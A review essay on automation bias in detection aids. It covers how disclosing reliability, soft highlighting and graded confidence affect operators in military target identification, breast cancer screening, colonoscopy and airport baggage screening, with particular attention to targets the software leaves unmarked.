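Operators may give a good aid too little weight because they don't know how good it is. That can't be the whole explanation, since Bartlett and McCarley's participants knew their aid was right 93% of the time and still underused it. But many operators know much less about their aids. Designers can tell them the aid's overall reliability or show how certain the software is about each mark. They can also make the marks less conspicuous, so that the marks draw less attention away from everything left unmarked.

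### Telling operators how often the aid is right

Soldiers can use a combat identification aid to avoid shooting their own side. *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2009) describes a design in which friendly units carry transponders that return a coded signal when someone aims the right infrared or radar transmission at them. A returned signal identifies a friend, but no signal could mean the target is an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed.

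In a 2009 experiment that Schuler describes, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands simulated a rifle-mounted aid whose answer "friend" was always right, but whose answer "unknown" could mean a friend, an enemy or a neutral person. They compared a 67% reliable aid, an 80% reliable aid and no aid, and told only some participants the aid's positive predictive value. Those who knew it relied on the aid more appropriately, following it about as much as its accuracy justified. Schuler also lists the experiment among those in which disclosure improved overall performance, but he gives no error rates, so his description doesn't show whether these participants shot fewer friends.

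Telling people which way an aid is biased also changes how they use it. Reiner and colleagues suggested telling soldiers because those in their study adjusted too little to a detector that favoured hostile or friendly figures. In Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, the Canadian defence researcher Justin Hollands reports that participants who knew of a detector's bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. They detected targets much better with the detector than without it, whichever way it was biased. But soldiers who follow a bias towards hostile figures more closely will also shoot more of the friends that the detector marks as hostile.

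Telling users about an aid's limits can't supply information that the aid lacks. Bryant and Smith also tested a display of friendly units' positions, and found that a ten-second lag made it less useful whether or not users knew about the lag. Users who know that a symbol is ten seconds old still don't know where the friendly soldier has gone since.

It also matters which figure operators receive. Schuler reanalysed a 2020 experiment by Du and colleagues, in which 60 students did a tracking task while an aid checked images for threats. The aid was 74% reliable in one block of 50 trials and 90% reliable in the other. One group learned the aid's overall reliability, another its hit and correct rejection rates, and another its PPV and negative predictive value (NPV). These are the results for the second half of each block:

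| What participants knew | Silences accepted without checking, 74% aid | Total score, 74% aid | Silences accepted without checking, 90% aid | Total score, 90% aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 49% | 265 | 80% | 297 |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | 36% | 256 | 59% | 285 |
| PPV and NPV | 85% | 278 | 89% | 309 |

The 74% aid had an NPV of 92%, so participants could usually trust it when it gave no cue. They couldn't tell this from the overall figure of 74%. To work it out from the hit rate (87%) and correct rejection rate (69%), they would also need to know the base rate and apply Bayes' theorem, which few people can do unaided. Schuler cites a 1998 study in which Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 48 physicians to work out the predictive value of medical tests. The physicians succeeded in 10% of cases when they received probabilities and 46% when they received counts of patients.

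Participants who knew the PPV and NPV gained their extra points mainly on the tracking task, because they spent less time checking. Schuler reports that knowing these values had no significant effect on how well they detected threats.

Every group in that experiment received some information about the aid, so Schuler ran another experiment with an uninformed group. In this one, 78 students completed 100 trials with an aid that was 70% reliable, with a positive predictive value of 67% and a negative predictive value of 75%. One group saw the predictive values as percentages, another saw them as frequencies, and the uninformed group had to learn from feedback after each trial.

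The information made no significant difference to performance. In the last quarter of the experiment, the average total score was 276 without information, 280 with percentages and 284 with frequencies. After an alert, all three groups were right between 74% and 77% of the time.

Schuler concludes that informed participants adjusted slightly faster. By the third quarter, they obeyed about 56% of alerts without checking, and this share then levelled off. The uninformed group obeyed 48% without checking in the third quarter and 55% in the last. This evidence is weak because compliance did not differ significantly between the groups, and the uninformed students came from Schuler's earlier experiment.

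The feedback probably explains why the uninformed group caught up. Field operators often don't learn whether an alert was true, so telling them how reliable the aid is could help them more than it helped these students. But experience can override what people are told. In a 2016 study that Schuler reviews, Barg-Walkow and Rogers gave people correct or incorrect statements about a 75% reliable aid, and the statements affected neither compliance nor reliance over two to four days of use.

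In Schuler's two analyses, the quality of the aid influenced behaviour more than information about it did. He also cites Neyedli and colleagues (2011) among those who found better performance with more reliable aids. A more recent attempt to calibrate people's trust through feedback did no better than disclosure. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) reports that the feedback did not make people's use of automated advice more accurate.

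### Making the mark less conspicuous

A box around a suspected target is meant to be hard to ignore, but this is also a danger. Kneusel and Mozer (2016), in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, proposed replacing boxes with shading that grows stronger as the software's confidence rises. These soft highlights are less abrupt than boxes and also show how certain the software is. The Army scientists who recommended a soft glow inside rifle scopes wanted both features too.

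Gardony and colleagues (2022), in *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*, tested a soft highlight that gave no information about certainty. Forty soldiers guarded an entry point in virtual reality. On each trial, a figure in camouflage walked towards them among about ten visible civilians, and they had to decide from the camouflage pattern whether to shoot him or let him pass. They also had to report a civilian who appeared in a nearby window. Each soldier did 24 trials with yellow boxes, 24 with a soft yellow glow and 24 with no overlay. The aid always marked the approaching figure, but each civilian also had a one-in-three chance of being marked, so three or four of the civilians in view were usually falsely marked.

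| | No overlay | Box | Soft highlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first look at the figure | no significant difference | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Errors in telling friend from enemy | no significant difference | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Distance of the figure at the decision | 27.7 m | 25.0 m | 27.3 m |
| Frustration rating | 36 | 38 | 45 |

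Neither overlay helped soldiers notice the figure sooner. Soldiers looked at him within a second on average, and he could appear in only four places, so there was little time to save. Errors depended on the camouflage, rising from 7% with a pure pattern to 50% with an almost even mixture. The overlays did not show whether the figure was hostile, so they could have improved identification only by giving soldiers longer to look.

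Soldiers noticed the civilian in the window about 88% of the time, with no overall difference between the overlays. The one difference was that soldiers using the soft highlight reported 81% of the civilians who appeared while they were looking at the approaching figure, compared with 90% of those whose appearance did not depend on where they were looking. Several soldiers said the soft highlight hurt their eyes. Gardony and colleagues had given it a grainy texture and made it fluctuate four times a second to imitate the limits of real headsets, which may have produced a flicker.

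The test of awareness was fairly easy. The civilian appeared on about 80% of trials, in one of four windows, and kept moving. Noticing a rare target that the operator has no reason to expect is a very different task. The experiment also can't show whether a false mark makes soldiers shoot civilians. The two triggers recorded only a judgement about the figure in camouflage, so false marks could only distract. The experiment does show that softening a mark isn't enough to produce a benefit, and that a poorly drawn glow can be worse than a box.

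### Showing certainty case by case

Alerts can be graded, such as "possible target" and "probable target", instead of only on or off. Schuler describes a 1988 experiment in which Sorkin and colleagues compared four-level alerts with on-off ones. Six students completed roughly 8,000 trials while also tracking a target with a joystick. The graded alerts helped only when the tracking was difficult. In 2017, Fletcher and colleagues gave people a graded aid for spotting possible enemy submarines on a simulated radar. The aid changed how readily they reported a submarine and where they directed their attention, but not how well they told submarines from other objects.

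The largest of these experiments, reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), found no overall benefit. In it, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice from an aid that was right 75% of the time. About half of the students were also told whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they knew meant 90% and 60%.

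The students did use the labels, taking longer and rejecting more of the aid's advice when it was only somewhat confident. But they rejected more correct advice as well as more wrong advice, so they got no better at telling the two apart. Accuracy, speed, workload and trust were about the same as for students who saw no labels.

Advice labeled "somewhat confident" was right 60% of the time, so it was still more likely to be right than wrong, and the label did not change which answer was best. The label could improve decisions only by showing students when to examine the evidence more closely, and they evidently did not learn enough from doing so.

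The labels were more informative in a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, which the 2024 article reviews. Pilots used an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. It was right on 89% of high-confidence trials but only 25% of low-confidence trials. If there were two possible answers and both confidence levels were equally common, a pilot who always followed the aid would be right 57% of the time, and one who did the opposite whenever confidence was low would be right 82% of the time. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. However, some of them rejected all low-confidence advice, even when it was correct.

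Workload may also explain some of the disagreement. According to the 2024 article, participants had a second task in the experiments where graded alerts helped, as did Sorkin's participants. A busy operator can't check everything and needs to know what to check first.

The same students benefited more from seeing the aid's reasons. When the display showed how the aid had scored each vehicle on travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery, they accepted more of its correct advice and decided faster. But they did not reject more of its wrong advice, which an explanation might have been expected to expose.

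Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, tried showing the aid's certainty in a headset. They used the virtual guard post again and placed a threat estimate above the box around the approaching figure. The estimate appeared as either a bar or a row of ten dots, which filled up as the estimate moved from "friendly" to "enemy". It changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure came closer. The researchers expected both displays to reduce errors, and the dots to work best, because people tend to understand "eight out of ten" better than a percentage.

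Among the 29 soldiers analysed, there was little evidence that the dots or the bar changed the overall error rate. The displays did seem to change which errors soldiers made about distant figures in unmixed camouflage. With only a box, soldiers were cautious about answering "enemy", and about 18% of their "enemy" answers were wrong. With the dots 33% were wrong, and with the bar 39%. These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest more shots at friendly soldiers with either display.

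Gardony and colleagues interpret the loss of caution as greater trust in the display when the figure was hard to see. If so, the soldiers relied on the display most when it was least accurate, since the simulated estimate improved only as the figure approached. The experiment provides no usable evidence on speed, because a programming error delayed some of the responses. A points system also encouraged everyone to hurry, and this time pressure may well have mattered more than anything on the display. Decisions took an average of 3.3 seconds, compared with 15.7 in the 2022 experiment, and the error rate with unmixed camouflage was 27% instead of 7%.

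### When the stated certainty is wrong

Software is well calibrated if its stated certainty matches how often it is right. For example, nine in ten of the marks it labels 90% certain should be on targets. An operator who has learned to accept these marks without checking will be wrong about one in ten of them. If only half of them are on targets in a new place, the same operator will be wrong about five in ten, and the display won't show that anything has changed.

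Calibration can fail even if the software still distinguishes targets from other things as well as before. If its designers calibrated it on images in which half of the locations held targets, but only 1% of locations hold targets in use, a mark with a stated certainty of 90% is correct only 8.3% of the time. This happens for the same reason that a low base rate lowers an aid's PPV. Designers can correct for this if they know the new base rate, but a commander searching for hidden launchers seldom knows it.

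Unfamiliar objects cause a problem that is harder to correct. According to the 2024 headset article, target classifiers perform poorly in complex, changing environments that their training data did not fully represent. Software that was not trained on a certain kind of farm machine may give it a high score because it resembles a missile launcher. Ideally, the software would detect that the object was unlike anything in its training data and withhold the label or show low certainty. But this detection also relies on limited training data, so it needs testing in the places where the aid will operate.

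Poor calibration does less harm when people use the aid's certainty only to decide where to look first. Kneusel and Mozer asked 25 people to find ten 2s among 100 handwritten digits, with darker digits showing higher confidence. The scores came from a simulated classifier. In the weakest version that carried any information, its statistics imply that a digit with a score of 90% was a 2 only about a quarter of the time. People still found eight of the ten targets faster with the highlights, in 10.7 seconds rather than 11.4. The benefit is small, and Kneusel and Mozer acknowledge that they tried several measures. But it makes sense, because a searcher who starts with the darkest digits needs only the order of the scores to be roughly right, while someone deciding whether to shoot needs the number itself to be right.

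### Finding the targets that have no mark

Reliability labels help an operator judge how far to trust a cue, but they don't directly help with finding targets that have no cue. None of these experiments on disclosing reliability measured whether people found more uncued targets. Earlier work found less tunnelling on cued objects when the cues were only partly reliable. Warning people that cues can be wrong might have a similar effect, but people in the earlier work experienced the errors themselves.

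The best evidence of a benefit is for graded highlights. In another of Kneusel and Mozer's experiments, 41 people found targets faster with graded shading than when the software darkened every digit above a threshold by the same amount. The difference was small to moderate. In a further experiment, which measured misses, 31 participants searched for up to two targets and decided when to stop. When there were two, they found more of them and finished sooner with shading from the better simulated classifiers. Random shading seemed to make them miss more.

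That experiment compared shading with no highlights, not with boxes. It also combined the results for strongly and faintly shaded targets, so it doesn't show how often people missed targets the software rated as unlikely. Both headset articles cite a more direct test by Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe (2017), who found that showing the software's confidence on a continuous scale reduced tunnelling in computer-aided detection. No one has yet shown the same for soldiers in moving scenes.

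Graded shading can help because it has no sharp cutoff between marked and unmarked objects. A half-hidden tank that scores just below the threshold for a box still gets a faint highlight, which the operator may notice. But software that has only learned to recognise vehicles won't highlight a roadside bomb, however finely the display is graded.

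## Do the effects appear in routine screening and military use?

Most of the experiments described so far lasted an hour or two, used students, and put a target in a large share of the images. Breast screening is a good place to check their results. The target is small and faint, software marks suspicious places, and fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer. Specialists examine the X-ray images (mammograms) for years, and researchers can eventually learn from biopsies and cancer registries which cancers the specialists missed. Armies publish far less about how their aids perform.

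In screening, a reader, usually a radiologist, decides whether to recall each woman for further tests. Medical papers use "sensitivity" to mean the share of cancers that readers recall, which is a hit rate rather than d'.

### Cancers that the software left unmarked

The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first software for marking possible abnormalities on mammograms in 1998. In *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments*, Zheng (2001) varied the accuracy of the marks while keeping the images the same. Seven radiologists read 120 cases, 85 of them with a verified abnormality, once without marks and four times with them. The marks covered 90% or 50% of the abnormalities, with 0.5 or 2 false marks per image.

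Radiologists did better with automated marks than without them when the marks covered 90% of the abnormalities and there were only 0.5 false marks per image. As the marks became less accurate, the radiologists' performance fell and they missed more abnormalities in unmarked areas, the effect that laboratory studies of tunnelling looked for.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Computer Aided Detection*, describe a British trial in which 50 experienced readers judged 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, with and without marks from detection software. The marks made no difference on average, but when Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed readers' notes on individual spots, they found two effects that had cancelled each other out. Compared with reading without the software, readers were more likely to examine a cancer and to judge it malignant if the software marked it, and less likely to do either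 if it did not.

In an earlier follow-up to the same trial, they used a test set with many cancers that the software had missed. Twenty readers from the British trial read it with the software's marks, and a comparable group read it without them. The readers with marks recalled 61% of the cancers, compared with 73% for the other group. When the software had placed no mark anywhere on a cancer patient's mammogram, the readers with marks recalled 33% of the cancers and the other group recalled 54%. Some of the gap could reflect differences in skill between the two groups. However, in a 2006 experiment that Alberdi and colleagues review, Taplin and colleagues had the same 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without the software. Those radiologists also found fewer of the visible unmarked cancers when they used it.

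Alberdi and colleagues suggest several reasons. Readers may search less thoroughly because they expect the software to find what they miss. They may also notice an ambiguous spot but be reassured because the software did not mark it. Or they may be less inclined to recall the woman when they first see the spot, because they know the software will give a second opinion. In the last two cases, the reader has seen the cancer, so a more thorough search would not help. The software's label warned users not to drop a suspicious finding because it had no mark, but readers may have done so without realizing it.

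### Why the older software brought little benefit

By 2008, radiologists in the United States were using marking software for 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. According to a summary by Alberdi and colleagues, Fenton and colleagues (2007) examined decisions about more than 200,000 women at 43 centres and found more recalls and biopsies with the software but almost no improvement in cancer detection.

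In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) compared 495,818 mammograms read with computer-generated marks and 129,807 read without them. The 271 radiologists read them in ordinary clinics between 2003 and 2009.

| | With marks | Without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers recalled | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Healthy women not recalled | 91.6% | 91.4% |
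| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Cancers recalled by the 107 radiologists who read both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

The last row suggests that the marks did harm, and Lehman and colleagues were concerned that radiologists were overlooking unmarked cancers. They also urged caution because the result came from a subgroup. These 107 radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without marks, which would have included about 230 cancers at the study's overall rate. Nobody assigned the software at random, so the clinics with and without it may have differed in other ways. The main result, that the software brought no benefit, is based on far more data.

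The false marks help explain it. Lehman and colleagues calculated that, at best, the software would reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women. To find it, the radiologist would have to pick out one correct mark among 2,000 to 4,000 false ones.

The software also tended to miss the same cancers as people did. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, show why this matters. If the software misses a share m of cancers and the reader, searching independently, overlooks a share h, then

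share that both miss = m × h + covariance

The covariance is positive when the cancers that are hard for the software are also hard for the reader. For example, if the software misses 10% of cancers and the reader misses 20%, then 2% are missed by both when the covariance is zero, but 7% when it is 0.05. In the British trial, the software usually marked the cancers that readers would have recalled without it and missed most of those that readers would have missed.

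### What the Swedish trial found

Newer software is trained on very large collections of mammograms. The strongest evidence on it comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), which randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other, the software first scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists then read each examination that scored 10, about a tenth of the total, and one radiologist read each of the rest.

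The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years.

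| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers recalled, as a share of screening and interval cancers | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women not recalled | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and no significant increase in false alarms. Interval cancers are the better test of whether the software led them to miss cancers, and they did not increase significantly. The ratio of the interval cancer rate in the AI group to that in the control group was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which is compatible with an increase of up to 18%, within the 20% limit that the researchers had set in advance.

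The improvement in the hit rate needs careful interpretation because most of the extra cancers found in the AI group would probably not have become apparent within two years. Women were assigned at random, so the two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, going by the published rates. A later screening round might have caught many of the extra cancers at a larger size, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues report that most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and that there was no increase in the lowest-grade non-invasive cancers. The trial did not measure deaths or unnecessary treatment.

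Results from ordinary clinics are similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review of the field, reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations after AI came into use, while false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. It also cites a German study of 463,094 women, in which detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, with a similar number of recalls. Neither comparison was randomised, so both are weaker evidence than the Swedish trial.

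### What changed between the two generations

The software became more accurate. The older product that Alberdi and colleagues studied made about two marks per case in one evaluation, most of them false. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the software used in MASAI had, in earlier tests, given its top score to 87% to 90% of the cancers found by screening. If screening found five cancers in 1,000 women, about four would be among the roughly 100 examinations with the top score.

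Accuracy has improved less for the cancers that people miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of a commercial system. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the figure was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the older version. With both kinds of cancer combined, a randomly chosen cancer case would score higher than a randomly chosen healthy one 92.8% of the time. If the scores of both groups are normally distributed with equal variance, that corresponds to a d' of about 2.1.

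Sorting the examinations also changed how radiologists spent their time. The older software added marks to the images but left the rest of the job unchanged. In MASAI, the scores determined which women's examinations a second radiologist read, so the sorting could have improved detection even if nobody had looked at the marks.

Finally, the Swedish researchers allowed marks only on examinations with scores of 8 to 10, about 30% of the total. The marks stayed hidden until the radiologist had read the images and turned them on. Strigini and colleagues had argued in 2003 that this order protects the reader's own judgement better than showing the images and marks together. But they doubted that readers would always follow it, particularly since working from the marks is faster.

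MASAI tested these changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Hiding the marks also didn't keep readers from being influenced, because they could see the overall score before they looked at the mammogram. A low score might have led them to search less carefully. To test this, researchers would have to hide the score from some readers and compare how many cancers each group found in low-scoring examinations.

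### Readers still miss what current software misses

Better software has not removed the effect that Alberdi and colleagues found. In *Automation bias in action*, an eye-tracking study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), ten readers from the British screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a current commercial AI. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the median share that readers recalled fell from 71% to 39%.

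The readers' eyes stopped slightly less often on these cases, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain the whole loss, so readers may also have judged what they saw differently. They always did the AI reading second, which could have affected the results, though remembering the cases should have helped them. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the researchers also noted the readers had little experience with AI.

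In an earlier eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 screening radiologists from ten institutions read mammograms with and without AI. With AI, they spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. This saves effort when the AI is right but leaves less time to find a cancer elsewhere.

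How can readers lose so much on unmarked cancers while a large trial shows a benefit? Suppose the software leaves a share m of cancers unmarked. Let L be the number of percentage points by which readers' detection of those cancers falls, and G the number by which their detection of marked cancers rises. The aid increases the total found only if

G > L × m ÷ (1 − m)

Taib and colleagues found a loss of 32 points on cancers the software left unmarked. If the software leaves 10% of cancers unmarked, a gain of 3.6 points on the others offsets that loss. The gain would have to be 17 points if it leaves 35% unmarked, as in their test set, and 32 points if it leaves 50%. The overall harm from the same tendency in readers can therefore be small or large, depending on how accurate the software is.

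Marks on healthy tissue did not cause a similar problem. In the 14 healthy cases with false marks that Taib and colleagues included, the median share that readers correctly left alone rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. The marks came with suspicion scores from 10 to 100, and low scores may have reassured readers. The AuntMinnie article *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one healthy case with marks scored at 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without AI, but only two did with it.

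Readers are much more vulnerable when the software states a conclusion. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists put mammograms into standard categories of suspicion. A simulation presented as AI suggested the wrong category for 12 of 40 cases. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were right 80% and 20% of the time. The results show that expertise reduces automation bias without removing it. They don't predict how often errors would occur in a clinic, because the software gave ten correct suggestions first to build confidence, and its later error rate was unrealistically high.

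### Rare targets and long use

Even experiments with radiologists usually contain far too many cancers to represent routine screening. In Taib and colleagues' test set, 40 of the 60 cases had cancer. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports that radiologists reading a test set with many cancers found a much larger share of them than the original readers had in routine screening, but also raised many more false alarms. They seem to have needed less evidence to report a cancer because they expected more of them. AI reduced their hit rate by 7% and their reading time by 38%.

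In routine work, a reader may already be more willing to dismiss an ambiguous spot, and the absence of a mark could add to that. But if the reader would have dismissed the spot anyway, the missing mark makes less difference. The enriched tests can't show which effect is larger, so they could overstate or understate the harm in clinical work.

Experiments that last an afternoon also can't show how skill changes over months. Sánchez describes a 2025 study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who looked for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, during colonoscopy. Their clinics had introduced AI that marked possible growths on the video. In procedures without AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. Differences in patients or season may explain some of the drop, since the study had no comparison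 group. If the decline in skill is real, an aid can appear to become more valuable because using it has made people worse at working without it.

The marks can also help a lot while they are on. Sánchez reviews a randomised trial of 685 colonoscopy patients in which the marks raised the share in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Colonoscopy is more like searching drone video than mammography is, because the view keeps moving and a target may be visible only briefly.

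### Airport baggage

Airport screeners search for weapons and explosives that almost never appear. In the cabin baggage experiment described earlier, an aid that greatly improved novices' detection did little for certified screeners. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, found a similar difference among working screeners at two airports. Automated explosives detection helped screeners with less than a year in the job detect both complete bombs and bare explosive material. Experienced screeners were already good at recognising complete bombs, and the automation helped them detect only the bare material.

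The difference arises because a complete bomb has wires and a detonator that a trained person can recognise, while a block of explosive can look like any other dense object. The machine measures properties of the material that a screener can't easily see. This is a case of low covariance, where the software is good at detecting the targets that people find hardest.

Hättenschwiler and colleagues also found that detection was better when an alarm automatically sent the bag for further inspection than when the screener could clear the bag after looking at the image, so screeners must have cleared some true alarms. The automatic rule also sent more harmless bags for inspection. Radiologists also dismiss correct alerts. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the AI had correctly flagged 13 of the 45 cancers that the second reader missed. Professionals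 thus give correct alerts too little weight, as laboratory participants did.

Unlike most other users of these aids, airports can insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real passengers' bags and tell screeners immediately afterwards whether they found them. This makes targets less rare and gives screeners feedback that their ordinary work would almost never provide.

### What is known about military aids in the field

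Public figures on the accuracy of military aids are scarce. The best known are for Project Maven, a US programme that uses AI to find objects in drone and satellite images. Bloomberg, in *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024), reported that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven and about 30% for Maven in snow. These figures are more than two years old and don't show how well current versions work. They also don't include a false alarm rate, so nobody can calculate d' or PPV from them.

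Maven's worse performance in snow matters more than the exact numbers. A hospital can test software on its own patients before using it, but an army may have to fight in a place, season or weather that its training images did not cover. The enemy also has good reason to hide vehicles or build decoys, a problem radiologists don't face. If Maven missed 70% of tanks in snow and operators' detection of those unmarked tanks fell by 32 percentage points, as the radiologists' did, their detection of marked tanks would have to rise by 75 points to compensate. Operators might notice such poor performance and start searching for themselves, but only if they could see what the software was missing.

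The evidence on the new drone system for infantry squads has the same problem. Lafontaine reports that forward observers used the system at a large exercise in 2025 to search beyond their own line of sight. An exercise like this can show whether soldiers like a system and can operate it. To learn how many targets they miss because of it, the army would need to know where every target was and have similar soldiers search the same ground without the software.

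Experiments with trained personnel give some guidance. Like civilians, soldiers in the nuclear device experiment overlooked uncued targets, and expert radar analysts reported more false targets when the marks were more reliable. But soldiers who could zoom in to check for a rifle coped well with marks that were several degrees off. Training therefore seems to help mainly when operators have something to check the marks against.

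In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy. Some participants could change their answer after seeing advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. A short introduction to an aid might therefore make some operators trust it too much. But the participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, and the study compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI, so it doesn't show what a training course would do.

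### Which laboratory findings should carry over

| Laboratory finding | Should it carry over? | What changes the harm in the field |
|---|---|---|
| People overlook unmarked targets | Yes, among radiologists with old and new software | Larger if the software misses many targets; probably smaller if people search before seeing the marks |
| People accept wrong marks | Yes, where the evidence is unclear | Larger with poor images or little time; smaller if a closer look settles the matter |
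| Many false alarms make people ignore alerts | In some jobs | Larger when people are busy; smaller when a missed target could be disastrous |
| People give a good aid too little weight | Yes, among radiologists and baggage screeners | Larger as the aid becomes more accurate than its user |
| Aids below about 70% reliability do harm | Not as a general limit | Depends on the base rate, the task and the user's skill |

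Older mammography software is a good test of the 70% figure. It made about two marks per case, and fewer than one woman in a hundred had cancer, so it probably put a false mark on most healthy cases. If so, it was right about fewer than half of all cases, yet Lehman and colleagues found almost the same overall results with and without it. Radiologists could dismiss most false marks quickly and were skilled enough to read mammograms without the software. A gunner who has to turn a turret towards each false alarm would lose much more time.

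A cry-wolf effect is hard to recognise in practice, as the same software shows. Lehman and colleagues cite a large experiment in which the software's marks had no overall influence on radiologists' interpretations. The radiologists may have checked every mark and rejected nearly all of them, or they may have stopped looking at the marks. Either way, the results would be much the same until the software marked a cancer that the radiologists had overlooked.

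### Searching and approving

In every breast screening trial described here, a radiologist looked at the whole mammogram. Some military systems could give operators the narrower job of approving or rejecting each possible target that the software finds and shows them. The infantry drone already searches for targets, and the squad leader whom Lafontaine quotes particularly liked the idea of choosing which detected target to nominate for attack.

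Strigini and colleagues' second model makes the difference between these jobs clear. If the software misses a share m of targets, then

operator's miss rate = m × (miss rate on targets the software missed) + (1 − m) × (miss rate on targets it found)

For an operator who sees only nominated targets, the first miss rate is 100%. Suppose, for illustration, that operators accept 95% of true marks and that those who also search find 40% of unmarked targets, roughly what Taib and colleagues' readers managed with AI. Out of 100 targets:

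| Targets the software marks | Found by an operator who also searches | Found by an operator who only approves |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | about 90 | about 86 |
| 50 | about 68 | about 48 |

When the software works well, an operator who also searches finds only about four more targets, and a commander might reasonably decide that the operator's time is better spent elsewhere. In unfamiliar conditions, searching adds 20 targets. An operator who only approves nominations can't tell that the software is missing more targets, because the display shows fewer nominations whether the software is failing or there are fewer targets. MASAI's good results are therefore weak evidence for systems in which people only approve nominations.

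Approving nominations can also make false ones harder to catch. A small picture cropped around a vehicle may omit the school next to it or the road on which a friendly convoy is due. If the operator can open the full video, the task becomes more like the searches in which people did well, but this takes time. An operator who spends 20 seconds on each nomination can examine three a minute, so if the software produces ten a minute, the operator can only glance at most of them.

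Errors may also stay hidden for longer in military use. Sánchez describes software for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals had installed before anyone independently tested it. The test showed that it missed two-thirds of cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had not recognised how poorly it performed because they saw one patient at a time, even though they usually learned what happened to each patient. Military operators may not learn the outcome, because an attack may leave too little of a vehicle to show whether it was a launcher or a truck, and perhaps nobody will go to look.

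Hall quotes an editorial on Taib and colleagues' study in which the radiologist Paola Clauser recommends regularly testing clinical AI on a separate set of local cases. She warns that readers used to an AI performing well may not notice when a software update changes its performance. An army could test its own system the same way, using images from the area where it is operating, provided people had searched them thoroughly first.

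Checking a random sample of the images that the software left unmarked would be a slow way to find missed targets. If the aid from the earlier example searched 10,000 locations at a base rate of 1%, it would leave about 8,920 unmarked, and only ten of those would contain targets. More than half of all random samples of 500 unmarked locations would therefore contain no missed target. Placing known vehicles in the search area, or inserting pictures of them into the video as airports do with weapons, would reveal misses much sooner. The inserted pictures would have to include camouflaged vehicles and bad weather, since easy targets would make the software look better than it is.
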